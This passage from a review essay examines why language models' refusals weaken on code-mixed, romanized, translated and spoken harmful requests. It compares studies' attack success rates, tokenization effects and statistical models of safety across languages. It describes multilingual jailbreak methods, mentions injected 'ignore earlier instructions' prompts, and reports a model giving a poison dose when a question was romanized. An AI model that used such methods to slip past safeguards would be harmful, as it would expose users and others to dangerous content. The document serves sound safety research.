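Claude 3 Sonnet is the exception, giving harmful replies to fewer of the mixed requests than of the Javanese or Korean ones (13.40% for Korean). Yoo and colleagues suspect that Anthropic had trained Claude on these requests, since most came from Anthropic's own dataset. This would explain the low rates overall and fit the view that safety depends on training coverage, but it wouldn't explain why Claude did worse on the Korean requests than on the mixed ones.

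All six models understood the mixed requests less well than the English ones, but poor comprehension cannot explain the harmful replies, because a model that misunderstands a request is unlikely to give a harmful answer to it. Qwen 1.5 understood the mixed requests best and also had the highest attack success rate. It had evidently learned to understand mixed text but not to refuse harmful requests written in it.

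In a larger experiment, the researchers generated about 161,000 requests from combinations of two, four, six, eight or ten languages and tested GPT-4o and Llama 3 on them. The attack success rate rose with the number of languages. To measure the effect of rarity, they kept the number at six and gave each language a score: 0 for English, 1 for high-resource, 2 for medium-resource and 3 for low-resource. Mixtures with higher total scores drew more harmful replies.

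This is the best evidence in the paper for thin training, because the request stayed the same while the languages changed. But hardly anyone writes in eight languages at once, so some of the effect may come from the oddness of the text. Yoo and colleagues report, however, that mixing two languages, as many bilingual people do, was also more effective than using one. The rarer languages also have less familiar spellings and scripts, which could have caused failures by themselves.

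Word choice may matter too. When Yoo and colleagues replaced human translations with a language model's, attack success fell from 29.52% to 22.70% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 26.03% to 23.46% for GPT-4o. They suppose that the human translators had used slang and jargon to refer to harmful things indirectly, while the language model's formal wording was easier to catch. Slang often includes borrowed words with local senses, so this explanation is relevant to loanwords. But they did not count the slang or replace it with neutral words. GPT-4o's comprehension also rose from 67% to 87%, so the language model's translations may have been clearer.

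Deng and colleagues had found a small difference in the opposite direction. When they gave ChatGPT the same requests in one language at a time, 11.15% of the machine translations drew unsafe replies, compared with 10.19% of the human translations. If slang were hiding the harm, the human translations should have drawn more unsafe replies in that test too.

### How a dangerous word loses influence

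Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, examined what mixing does to individual words. They mixed English with ten other languages, with the other language supplying about 60% of each request. On 814 requests about widely recognised harms, the average attack success rates of three small models were:

| Model | English | Mixed |
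|---|---|---|
| Phi (4B) | 9.19% | 67.58% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 27.84% | 49.08% |
| Mistral (7B) | 18.24% | 72.07% |

The paper's text gives slightly different averages for Phi, 9.46% and 69.08%, but the discrepancy is tiny compared with the increase. A bigger concern is that GPT-4o was the only judge. If it uses a lower threshold for labeling mixed-language replies as harmful, all three increases are too large.

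To find out which words had influenced a reply, the researchers used a method called integrated gradients. It starts from a neutral input, such as embeddings filled with zeros, and moves in small steps towards the real text. At each step it measures how much a slight change in a word's embedding would change the model's output. The word's attribution score is roughly:

attribution = (the word's embedding − the neutral embedding) × the average sensitivity of the output along the way

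Banerjee and colleagues scaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. In one example, they gave Mistral a leading question that presented immigrants as destructive. Mistral's answer avoided the prejudice in English but repeated it when the question mixed Hindi and English. The score for the English word *immigrants*, which appeared in both versions, fell from 0.87 to 0.41. An English word for destruction scored 0.92, while its Hindi counterpart, *nuksan*, scored 0.33. The example needs some caution because the paper gives a third word, with an English score of 0.79, as *waste* in the text and *deface* in the figure.

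To compare many sentences, the researchers ranked the words in each one by attribution and used the inverse of the rank:

loss of influence = (1 ÷ rank in English) − (1 ÷ rank in the mixed version)

The measure mostly reflects changes among the most influential words. A word that drops from first to fourth place loses 0.75, but one that drops from fifth to eighth loses only 0.075. When mixing turned a safe reply into a harmful one, words such as *disgusting* and *parasites* lost a lot of influence. When both replies were safe, or both were harmful, the rankings barely changed.

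The scores measure how much each word influenced the reply that the model actually gave. A reply that objects to a prejudiced question probably depends heavily on the prejudiced words, while a reply that goes along with the question depends more on the rest of the sentence. The dangerous words' loss of influence may therefore reflect the kind of reply given, and may not mean that the model failed because it overlooked them. This would also explain why the rankings were stable when the two replies were of the same kind.

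### Changed surroundings, unchanged meaning

The scores do not favour the view based on changed meanings. *Immigrants* had the same spelling in both versions of the question and, like most switched words, presumably kept its English sense. Only the text around it had changed. A model with little safety training on mixed text might well fail to connect the word with danger there. Unfamiliar spelling could also be a cause, because the Hindi was romanized.

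Changed meanings should affect attribution scores differently than thin safety training does. If a classifier applies the English sense of *Shitstorm* to a German sentence, the word should have too much influence, as *porca puttana* did in Nozza's experiment with Italian tweets, whereas the dangerous words in the study by Banerjee and colleagues had too little influence. A loanword that became more dangerous when speakers borrowed it should also have too little influence, but even in plain sentences in a language that the safety training covers well. Attribution scores for loanwords in ordinary, unmixed text could help researchers separate the two explanations.

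In tests on Mistral, the researchers also translated only some of the words in each English question, starting with those that contributed most to its toxicity score. Full Bengali-English mixing gave an attack success rate of 64%. Translating only the most toxic word gave 28%, and translating the two most toxic gave 18%, close to the 20% for the original English. The corresponding Spanish rates were 76%, 51% and 39%, so attacks using partial translations still succeeded about two to three times as often as those in the original English, at 19%. Translating less toxic words instead gave an average rate of 64% to 65%, not far below the 72% for full mixing.

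Banerjee and colleagues conclude that context matters more than the toxic words. This makes it less likely that these failures depended on how the model understood a few alarming words. However, translation may have made some questions milder. In one of the paper's examples, the Bengali word *pagol* ("mad person") replaced "psychopaths". A milder question could draw fewer harmful replies even if the model's defences were no stronger.

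They also argue that poor training alone does not explain the failures, which they attribute to "deeper attributional miscalibration". But poor training could cause the miscalibration. A model may assign the wrong importance to words in mixed text because its refusal training included few such texts. Only retraining the models on mixed requests could test this, and the study did not do so.

The differences between languages are a bigger problem for the view that training is too thin. If rarity were decisive, attacks using Bengali should have succeeded more often than attacks using German, which has far more text online. Yet attacks on Phi succeeded 84.32% of the time when German was mixed with English and 65.28% of the time when Bengali was. Mistral also did better with Bengali than with any of the other nine languages. These results conflict with the link to rare languages that Yoo and colleagues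 found. Thin training could still be the cause if the gap is in training on mixed-language requests. A developer may have included German requests in refusal training but none that switch between German and English.

### Spoken requests

In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) tested nine models that accept spoken input, using mixtures of well-resourced languages. They took 100 harmful requests in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, made mixed versions for every pair of languages, and converted everything to synthetic speech. The average attack success rate was 16.39% for requests in one language, 17.01% for mixtures that included English, and 20.92% for mixtures without English.

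Mixing a language with English therefore made almost no difference, whereas the study by Banerjee and colleagues found large increases. Mixtures without English raised the rates more, from 6.80% for single languages to 16.83% for GPT-4o and from 2.72% to 7.92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the single-language average includes English, usually the safest of the five, so part of this rise may come from leaving out English rather than from mixing.

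Ceccatelli and colleagues also used matching harmless requests to check how well the models understood the speech. The models complied with 70.9% of these requests in a single language but only 55.7% in mixtures without English, and off-topic replies rose from 4.6% to 16.7%. Poorer understanding should have reduced harmful answers to the dangerous requests, but these answers increased, so the models' refusals must have weakened as well.

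The researchers also added to the requests invented words that mean nothing in any language. The average attack success rate rose from 18.37% without these words to 24.6% when they equalled half the length of the original request. The models seldom took them to mean anything harmful. Since they had no meaning to change, unfamiliar words around a request seem to be enough to weaken refusal. Spelling and script are also unlikely causes, because eight of the nine models received the audio directly, without a transcript.

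### Newer chatbots and filters

Evaluations from 2026 show that the gap between English and other languages now varies a great deal from one model to another. Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, tested models in English and seven African languages. They separated refusals from "deflections", off-target replies that usually mean the model did not understand:

| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, African languages | Refused, English | Refused, African languages |
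|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 90.7% | 83.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 81.0% | 43.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 2.4% | 76.0% | 53.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar attack success rates in English and in African languages, but in the African languages it refused much less often and deflected more often (44.0%, versus 21.9% in English). If a later version understood these languages better without further refusal training, some of the deflections might become harmful answers. The judge, GPT-4.1, agreed less with human annotators in the lower-resource languages, so small differences between the rates mean little. All three companies have since released newer models.

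The safety gap between English and other languages has almost disappeared in some open models. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) translated 200 harmful requests into as many as 60 languages, without mixing languages within a request. The attack success rate against Olmo 3.1 rose from 0% in English to 13.7% on the translations. The rate for Qwen3.5 stayed below 1% on both, and one Llama model did worst in English. A model can evidently be safe in dozens of languages, so the other models' failures are avoidable.

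Separate safety classifiers also have trouble with mixed text. *Going PLACES* (2026) collected code-mixed prompts that people had written for image generators and ran them through ShieldGemma, a safety classifier from Google. For 2.13% of the prompts, ShieldGemma passed the mixed version but flagged the English translation. It rated more than 90% of all the prompts as safe in either form, so these cases make up more than a fifth of the prompts it flagged in English. However, the translation may have changed more than the language, for example by replacing slang with a blunter English word.

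*Indi-RomCoM* (2026) reports that most of the language models tested scored below 50% at detecting toxicity in romanized mixtures of Indian languages and English. It attributes the low scores to the models' English safety data, but the texts' unfamiliar spelling may also have contributed.

### Does more training help?

If thin safety training is the cause, adding safety examples in other languages should reduce the failures. In 2023, Deng and colleagues trained ChatGPT further on 500 examples spread over ten languages, fewer than a third of them about unsafe requests. Its average unsafe rate in the nine languages other than English fell from 10.19% to 3.95%.

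Shen and colleagues had less success with Llama 2. After they trained it on translated safety examples, its rate of harmful replies fell from 77.4% to 57.4% in high-resource languages but only from 80.4% to 70.6% in low-resource ones. A second method, which rewards the model for preferred replies, lowered the low-resource rate by only 2.4 points. They concluded that the bottleneck was pretraining. A model trained on very little Hausa text cannot learn much from safety examples in Hausa. On this account, thin coverage is still to blame, but the model lacks general knowledge of the language, and refusal training alone will not fix that.

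Results from more recent models suggest that this obstacle has shrunk. Neuwinger and colleagues trained several models on safety data in 44 languages. The average attack success rate across languages fell from 21.5% to 4.3% for a small Olmo model and from 15.9% to 1.7% for Llama 3.1, though both models also refused harmless requests more often. The models improved almost as much in languages absent from the safety data. These results support the claim that more varied safety training helps, but count against the idea that each language needs its own safety data.

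Measurements inside models also point to a difference between languages. *MPO* (2025) measured how strongly three models preferred safe replies to unsafe ones, and found a much weaker preference in lower-resource languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared models' representations of literally translated harmful prompts with their representations of versions adapted to the local culture. Within a language, the two representations were very similar, but both were only weakly connected to the models' representation of harm in English. The language mattered more than the local wording here, but the evidence is correlational and does not show that the weak connection causes unsafe replies.

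*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and attributes weak safety in these languages to several causes, including uneven pretraining, too few examples of native speakers' preferences, and poor transfer of safety from one language to another.

Still, a language's share of the training data cannot explain every failure, because word choice also matters within a single language. Neuwinger and colleagues built their requests from templates, changing only the names and terms in each sentence. Many templates drew unsafe replies with some terms and not with others, and these templates accounted for at least 60% of all unsafe replies. Generic terms and local ones, such as the names of local groups, led to failures at about the same rate, but often on different requests. Changing the terms also changed what the user was asking about,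 so the results don't show that a model misunderstood any word.

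## The view that spelling and script cause the errors

Bangla (Bengali) has its own script, but many people type it in Latin letters. A request means the same either way, and a person who reads both forms would judge them alike. A safety system may treat them differently because it first splits text into pieces, and a different spelling or script produces different pieces. If this causes the errors, a system can fail on a word whose meaning never changed, in a language it handles fairly well in the usual script.

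Romanized text is common. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) found that 83% of Hindi messages and 73% of Telugu messages to an Indian maternal-health charity used Latin letters. Testers also alter spelling to probe filters, but most romanized text is not written for that purpose.

### How a tokenizer cuts up a word

The program that does the cutting is called a tokenizer, and many developers build theirs with byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single characters or with bytes, the units in which computers store them. It finds the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large sample of text, joins that pair into a new piece and repeats the process, often until it has 100,000 pieces or more. Common strings end up as single pieces, while rare ones stay in fragments. Kumaresan, Muruganantham and colleagues explain in *BHARATI* (2026) that a sample dominated by English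 yields many pieces for Latin letters and few for Indian scripts.

The word "computer" shows the effect. Hindi speakers borrowed it with its meaning intact and write it as कंप्यूटर. In Latin letters, someone might spell the Hindi word *kampyutar*. Suppose a tokenizer has learned only from English, and its vocabulary includes *amp*, *ut*, *ar* and the whole word *computer*:

| Written form | Pieces | Number of pieces |
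|---|---|---|
| computer | computer | 1 |
| kampyutar | k + amp + y + ut + ar | 5 |
| कंप्यूटर | single bytes | 24 |

The tokenizer in this example is invented, but the Hindi spelling does take up 24 bytes, because it has eight characters and the standard encoding stores each as three bytes. The three forms share no pieces, so what a model has learned about the piece *computer* does not automatically apply to the other two. How a word is split depends on the tokenizer's training text and method. Kumaresan and colleagues trained their tokenizer on a balanced sample of seven languages, and it keeps a Hindi spelling of "computer" whole. *Comparative analysis of subword tokenization approaches for Indian languages* (2025) illustrates the effect of method with the Hindi word for diabetes, *madhumeh*, which one tokenizer kept whole and two others cut into *madhu* and *meh*.

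A model can learn that a series of fragments makes up a word if it sees enough examples, but irregular spelling spreads those examples over many variants. Loanwords may be especially prone to this because each language adapts their spelling, as with English *music* and German *Musik*. *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (Liao and Shi, 2026) found that English words with more relatives and loans in other languages were more likely to be cut in places that don't match their syllables, as when *musical* becomes *mus* and *ical*. This is only a correlation, and the tests concerned sound, not safety.

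Romanization can also make different words look the same. Nepali has borrowed "tin", and in Nepali script the loanword looks different from the native word for "three". Both become *tina*, or *tin* without the final vowel, in the automatic romanization that Pant, Newpane and colleagues (2026) used in *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*. Spellings that merged different words made up 13.8% of the running words in a sample of Nepali sentences. A change of script can thus give a loanword a false friend within its own language, even if the loanword's meaning has not changed.

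### The same prompts in three forms

Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *BanglaShield*, tested the effect of written form on safety directly. They collected 10,245 Bangla prompts from six datasets and used the datasets' own categories to label each one safe, offensive, harmful or severe. They then prepared three versions of every prompt:

- The Bangla-script version was the original text.
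- For the romanized version, a translation model changed the script and kept the words.
- For the code-mixed version, a program translated the prompt into English, Hindi or Urdu and used the translation to replace about 40% of the Bangla words. The new words appeared in their own scripts.

The three versions kept the same label. The researchers gave 2,049 of the prompts, 1,351 of them unsafe, to six language models and three guard models. None of the six was among the strongest models available at the time. The table gives the miss rates:

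| System | Bangla script | Code-mixed | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 47.4% | 47.3% | 49.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.2% | 46.8% | 60.7% |
| Command A+ | 49.2% | 57.9% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.8% | 55.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8% | 37.7% | 54.4% |
| TigerLLM (specialised in Bangla) | 47.6% | 49.6% | 67.4% |
| **Average of the six language models** | **47.0%** | **49.1%** | **63.4%** |
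| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |

Romanization raised the miss rate of every language model, though by only 1.7 points for Gemma 4. Command A+ did far worse than the rest, but even without it the average miss rate still rose by 12 points. Two of the guard models missed about twice as many romanized prompts as Bangla-script ones.

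Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, was also worse at telling unsafe prompts from safe ones when they were romanized, even though it missed fewer of the unsafe ones. In Bangla script, it flagged 42.7% of the unsafe prompts and 1.0% of the safe ones, a difference of 41.7 points. When the prompts were romanized, it flagged 19.8% of the safe ones, and the difference shrank to 28.4 points.

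The systems also did badly on ordinary Bangla. The language models missed 47.0% of the unsafe prompts in standard spelling and script, so about three quarters of their average miss rate on romanized text was present without any change to either. Limited safety training in Bangla could explain that part. Disagreement over labels may also have contributed, since a model might reasonably classify a question that is only offensive as safe.

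### A classifier trained on all three forms

Kabir and colleagues also trained their own classifier and named it BanglaShield as well. They started from MuRIL, a small model already trained on Indian languages, including text in Latin letters, and trained it further on 7,172 of the labelled prompts in all three forms. The classifier missed 0.7% of the unsafe test prompts in Bangla script, 1.0% in code-mixed text and 0.4% in romanized text.

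The comparison with the other systems makes BanglaShield look better than it is. BanglaShield had learned the labelling rules from thousands of examples, while the language models were given only the names of the four labels. Most of the safe test prompts (576 of 698) were also product complaints that the researchers had inserted into stock phrases, and a trained classifier could easily learn to recognise those phrases.

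A further experiment says more about the cause of the errors. The researchers trained separate versions of the classifier on one form each and tested them on all three. The scores are macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Trained on | Tested on Bangla script | Tested on code-mixed text | Tested on romanized text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 87.2 | 76.3 | 39.4 |
| Code-mixed text | 81.2 | 85.9 | 42.9 |
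| Romanized text | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |
| All three | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |

The version trained on Bangla script did well in that script and very badly on the same requests in Latin letters, although only the script had changed. The version trained on romanized text failed on Bangla script, so Latin letters were not harder in themselves. The classifier's performance depended on whether it had seen the written form in training.

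This result makes the spelling explanation harder to separate from insufficient safety training, because a missing written form is also a gap in the training data. The two explanations still lead to different advice. A developer who thinks the problem is too little Bangla might add thousands more examples in Bangla script, but judging by the table, these would do little for people who type Bangla in Latin letters.

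### Changing the words and changing the letters

Code-mixing replaced about 40% of the words but raised the language models' average miss rate by only 2.1 points. Romanization kept the words and changed their letters, and it raised the rate by 16.4 points. If word choice were the main cause of failures on such prompts, code-mixing should have raised the rate more than romanization did, so these results are fairly strong evidence against that explanation.

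The comparison is uneven, because romanization affected the whole prompt and code-mixing less than half of it. But accuracy did not fall noticeably more on prompts with more replaced words. The loss compared with Bangla script stayed between 1.5 and 2.0 points, whether the program had replaced under 38% of the words or at least 46%. The language of the new words also made little difference. Macro-F1 fell by 2.6 points with English words, 2.2 with Hindi and 1.8 with Urdu.

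A more serious limit is that the program took its replacements from a machine translation, which aims to preserve meaning and so would tend to avoid words that look right but mean something else in the other language. The study was not designed to test borrowed words that had changed meaning, so the small effect of code-mixing is weak evidence about them. Nobody checked the converted prompts by hand, and many of the mixed sentences were ungrammatical.

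Spelling also cannot explain every failure on mixed-language text. Banerjee and colleagues found that refusals weakened when they mixed English with German, which has a standard spelling in Latin letters. Ceccatelli and colleagues found that refusals also weakened in some of the spoken mixtures they tested.

### More pieces or unfamiliar pieces?

Romanization does not always split words into more pieces, so fragmentation does not always explain a model's errors on romanized text. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, counted the pieces in the same Bangla text in both scripts. The romanized version needed 0.32 times as many pieces as the Bangla-script version with GPT-4's tokenizer, 0.96 times as many with GPT-4o's, and 1.64 times as many with that of Sarvam-1, an Indian model. GPT-4.1 mini uses the same tokenizer as GPT-4o, so romanization probably hardly changed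 the number of pieces in the BanglaShield test, yet the model's miss rate rose by 9.4 points.

*Same Entity, Different Script* (Gopal, Patil and colleagues, 2026) suggests that familiar spelling matters more than script alone. It tested whether models could recognise that two names, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, belonged to the same person. When the questions were in Marathi, an Indian language written in Devanagari, the same script as Hindi, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1% of the matching pairs with names in Latin letters but only 8.5% with names in Devanagari. Romanizing the names automatically reduced the average number of pieces the model split each name into from 16.5 to between 7.7 and 10.4, but did not reliably improve the answers. Using each name's usual Latin spelling brought accuracy back almost exactly to the Latin-letter level. The automatic methods had produced that spelling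 for fewer than 5% of the names.

Latin letters helped in that test but hurt in the BanglaShield test. Both results make sense if models do best with the written form they have seen most often, which is probably the usual Latin spelling for many names in the first test and the Bangla script for most Bangla words. Models also differ in which script they handle better. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026), a study of derogatory Bangla, reports that the open model gpt-oss-120b understood 96.23% of the romanized items but 79.25% of those in Bangla script.

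### Failing to read and failing to act

A system may mislabel a romanized request because it cannot read the text, or because it reads the text but still makes the wrong decision. Khullar and colleagues tried to separate these causes in medical triage, where models had to decide whether a message described an emergency. They used GPT-4o to translate 453 English health prompts into six South Asian languages, each in both its native script and Latin letters. The models scored 5.4 points lower on average on the romanized versions, although the medical content was the same.

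The researchers also converted real romanized messages back into native script. This raised GPT-4o's score from 75.9 to 80.1 out of 100 and Qwen3-80B's from 70.5 to 78.0. Both ended up close to their scores on messages that users had written in native script, 78.5 and 78.2. The conversion changed the letters and was supposed to keep the words, so this is good evidence that written form caused much of the gap. However, GPT-4o did the converting and may also have corrected typing mistakes.

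Khullar and colleagues found that a model could understand a romanized message and still label it wrongly. To check whether the model had understood, they had another model read its reasoning. In Telugu, the model had misunderstood the message in about three quarters of its errors on real romanized messages. In Hindi, it had understood the message in about three quarters of its errors. Even on translated prompts that it had apparently understood in both scripts, it scored lower in Latin letters (70.9) than in native script (74.8).

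The BanglaShield study points to a similar split when models answer requests instead of labelling them. Four of the six models complied with a larger share of harmful and severe requests when the text was romanized. For GPT-4.1 mini, the share rose from 44.2% to 53.0%. That model refused to say how much poison would kill a fox in a garden when asked in Bangla script, but named a quantity when the question was romanized. Compliance fell sharply for Command A+, from 32.0% to 17.8%, and for TigerLLM, from 39.8% to 21.9%. The drops do not reflect greater caution, since these two models also gave suitable answers to only 25.2% and 32.8% of the romanized offensive prompts, most of which called for a helpful reply. Kabir and colleagues conclude that the two models probably did not understand the text.

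### When romanized text seems safer

*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), a large benchmark, appears to contradict the BanglaShield results. It tested 12 models with about 45,000 prompts in 12 South Asian languages. In the main part of the test, the models had to reply in a fixed format and choose to refuse, comply or abstain. The average attack success rate was 75.5% in native script, 41.6% in romanized text and 48.8% in text that combined lines of native script with romanized lines. Romanization lowered the rate in all 12 languages.

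Most of the prompts in this benchmark combined harmless Wikipedia passages with manipulative instructions, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. An attack succeeded if the model chose to comply, even though the task was harmless. A lower attack success rate therefore shows that the models agreed to fewer tasks, not that they recognised more danger. The fixed format also encouraged refusals. GPT-4o refused 65% of the harmless prompts without manipulation in that format, but none of them when it could answer freely. With free answers, the success rate on the manipulated prompts was close to 100% for nearly every model, since any reply without a refusal counted as a success.

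Both results could come from the same weakness. A model that reads romanized text poorly may be less likely both to comply with it and to label it dangerous. If the format lets the model refuse or abstain, it may do so, which lowers the attack success rate. The BanglaShield labels offered no such option, so a model that detected no danger would tend to choose "safe", which would explain the higher miss rate. The triage results fit this account. When "insufficient information" was an option, the four best models wrongly chose it for 25.2% of the non-emergency messages in Latin letters, compared with 12.8% in native script. This explanation remains an inference, because nobody has tested the same models on the same romanized prompts with and without a way to abstain.

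Pattnayak and Chowdhuri attribute the drop partly to the way tokenizers break up romanized text. Their own figures give this little support, because the correlation between the change in success and the number of tokens per character was only about 0.09.

Another reported example, a harmful request in Odia, does not fit the explanation based on harmless tasks. Several models answered it unsafely in Odia script but often refused the romanized version, which contains the English spelling *bomb*. English safety training would surely cover that word, so romanization may have made the request easier to recognise by restoring its familiar spelling. In the BanglaShield prompts, romanization sometimes produced unfamiliar spellings instead, turning the Bangla forms of "cancer" and "drone" into *Kansar* and *Dron*. Many people who type Bangla would probably keep the English spellings, so the automatically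 romanized prompts may make loanwords look harder for safety systems than they usually are.

Spelling can thus affect how a system handles a loanword whether or not the word's meaning has changed. To separate the two effects, a tester could write each romanized Bangla request in two versions that differ only in whether the loanword is spelled as in English or as it sounds in Bangla. Half the loanwords should be ones that kept their English meaning, and half should be ones that changed it. If spelling causes the errors, the unfamiliar phonetic spellings should produce more of them in both groups. If changed meanings cause the errors, they should be concentrated among the words whose meaning changed, and the English spelling might even make them worse by suggesting the English meaning.

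## The view that refusal mostly carries over between languages

A chatbot does not seem to need separate refusal training in every language. When Neuwinger and colleagues trained models on safety data in 44 languages, the models improved almost as much in languages the data did not include. One explanation is that a model uses largely the same internal process to refuse a request in Korean as in English. On this view, safety depends mainly on the model and partly on the language, and the remaining failures are scattered across particular requests in particular languages. Borrowed words might explain some of those failures, but not the broad pattern.

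### Separating the model, the language and the request

An attack success rate combines all these influences in one number. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) separates them using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. Here the chatbots were the students, the harmful requests were the questions, and a safe reply counted as a correct answer.

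The researchers tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. They ran most of them at four levels of randomness, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered the 315 MultiJail requests ten times in each of ten languages, producing about 1.9 million replies. GPT-5.2 graded the replies. On a sample, its verdicts of safe or unsafe matched one human evaluator's 93% of the time and another's 97% of the time.

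Their formula gives the probability of a safe reply:

P(safe) = sigmoid(a × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The sigmoid is the logistic function that the toy classifier used. The other terms are:

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| θ (theta) | How safe the model is overall |
| δ (delta) | How much safer this model is in this language than its overall safety would suggest (negative if it is less safe) |
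| β (beta) | How hard the request is to handle safely in English |
| γ (gamma) | How much harder this language makes requests in general |
| τ (tau) | The extra difficulty of this one request in this one language |
| a | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones |

The researchers set δ, γ and τ to zero for English, so in other languages these terms describe differences from English.

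Suppose *a* and θ are 1, δ and β are 0, and γ is 0.2. If τ is 0, the bracket is 0.8 and the probability of a safe reply is 0.69. If τ is 1.5, the bracket is −0.7 and the probability falls to 0.33, although the model and the language haven't changed. A larger *a* widens the gap. When *a* is 2.72, the average in the study, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.13.

The formula alone cannot show whether Swahili is harder in general or whether many separate Swahili requests each have a high τ. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages and kept their τ close to zero. For the others, they used a statistical method that pulls τ towards zero unless the replies provide good evidence for a larger value. τ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained, and it can have many causes.

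### One main factor behind refusals

Zhang and colleagues checked whether models handle different kinds of harm separately by using factor analysis, which looks for hidden quantities that could explain why many results rise and fall together. One factor dominated, with 7.37 times the weight of the next, and the researchers required a ratio of at least 3. Models that refused requests about one kind of harm generally refused the others too. On a second set of requests, XSafety, the ratio was only 3.31.

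A dominant factor does not prove that each model has a single refusal mechanism. A company that works hard on safety probably covers both weapons and fraud, so its models would score well on both even if they handled the two separately. Also, many of the 61 configurations are the same model run at a different level of randomness.

In a test that is more informative about languages, the researchers left out all the results for one language, fitted the formula to the other nine and predicted the missing results. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen safe result above an unsafe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The formula scored 0.875, compared with 0.701 for a simpler prediction from each model's overall safety rate. A model's behaviour in nine languages is thus a good guide to which requests it will refuse in a tenth.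 When the researchers left out results at random instead, including τ raised the score from 0.887 to 0.939. The failures tied to particular requests are therefore real, but accounting for them improves the predictions less than the shared pattern does.

### When English is the least safe language

English was the least safe of the ten languages for 22 of the 61 configurations, so thin safety training outside English does not fully explain the differences between languages. The 22 were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Grok gave harmful replies to 22.0% of the English requests but only 12.3% of the Bengali ones. For its non-reasoning versions, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%.

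The researchers checked whether Grok seemed safer in Bengali because it failed to understand the requests. They found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of its replies in the low-resource languages, and removing those replies changed the rates by less than one percentage point.

The figure of 22 counts some models several times, in different configurations. With one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for six of 16 models. The result also depends on which requests are used. On XSafety, English was again the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok ones among the 22.

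Translation could have contributed to the reversal by making some requests milder. Zhang and colleagues doubt that it explains the reversal, because every model family received the same translations and only some families did worst in English. But milder wording could have affected every family and still produced a reversal only in models without a larger weakness outside English. Zhang and colleagues do not know the mechanism, and suggest that companies may balance helpfulness and safety differently.

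Other studies also found that the safest language depends on the model. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) reports that English was among the least safe languages for Claude Sonnet but the safest for open models. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), the open model Llama 3.1 (8B) gave no unsafe replies to 75 English requests, but gave 35 unsafe replies to 375 requests in five other languages.

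*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compared models' safety scores on English requests alone with their scores on English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese requests combined. Adding the other languages lowered the average score of 12 models by only about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it raised the scores of both DeepSeek models by 0.03. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores in every language because a separate filter blocked every request before it reached the model, so their scores are not evidence about refusal.

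### Requests that changed meaning in translation

Zhang and colleagues had native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rate the MultiJail translations, and also measured translation quality automatically. The automatic scores had a correlation of only about −0.10 with τ, so they accounted for about 1% of its variation (the square of the correlation).

Bad translations were nevertheless over-represented among the requests with very high τ. The researchers list six severe mistranslations, and most of them turn on the meaning of one word:

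| English word | What the translation said | Language | τ | Safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot-wire (a car) | heat or warm a car | Bengali | 8.20 | 42.9% |
| drugs (sold to children) | medicine | Bengali | 5.19 | 69.6% |
| roofie (someone's drink) | secretly drink someone else's drink | Chinese | 1.80 | 91.1% |
| nuke (a country) | let a country build nuclear weapons | Bengali | 1.33 | 69.2% |

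A single word can thus greatly affect a safety result. But these errors occurred in translation, before any model read the request. A model that understood the Bengali perfectly would have seen a question about warming a car. If it answered and the judge marked the reply unsafe, the formula recorded a safety gap even though the model had made no mistake.

The error with "drugs" is the closest to a false friend. The English word can mean illegal drugs or medicines, and the translator chose a Bengali word for medicines. But the Bengali word is not borrowed from the English one, so the example is not evidence about loanwords.

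Mistranslation does not fully explain the result for "hot-wire" either. That request had a τ above 5 in seven of the nine languages other than English, including Thai (7.92), whose version is not on the list of severe mistranslations. English may be the unusual case. If models refuse the English phrase very readily, the request will look difficult in every other language, because τ always measures difficulty relative to English.

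The τ values of different languages also tend to rise and fall together. Two underlying patterns account for 53% of their variation, and the larger one affects all nine languages about equally. A loanword's changed meaning would normally matter only in the languages that borrowed it, so it is a poor explanation for difficulties that all nine share.

The native speakers also examined 30 requests that had a high τ despite perfect translations, and found cultural or conceptual gaps in 12. For example, a Thai speaker might see little danger in a request for the home address of an American financier. The published examples involve unfamiliar institutions, people and stereotypes, but no borrowed words or false friends.

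### A shared direction inside models

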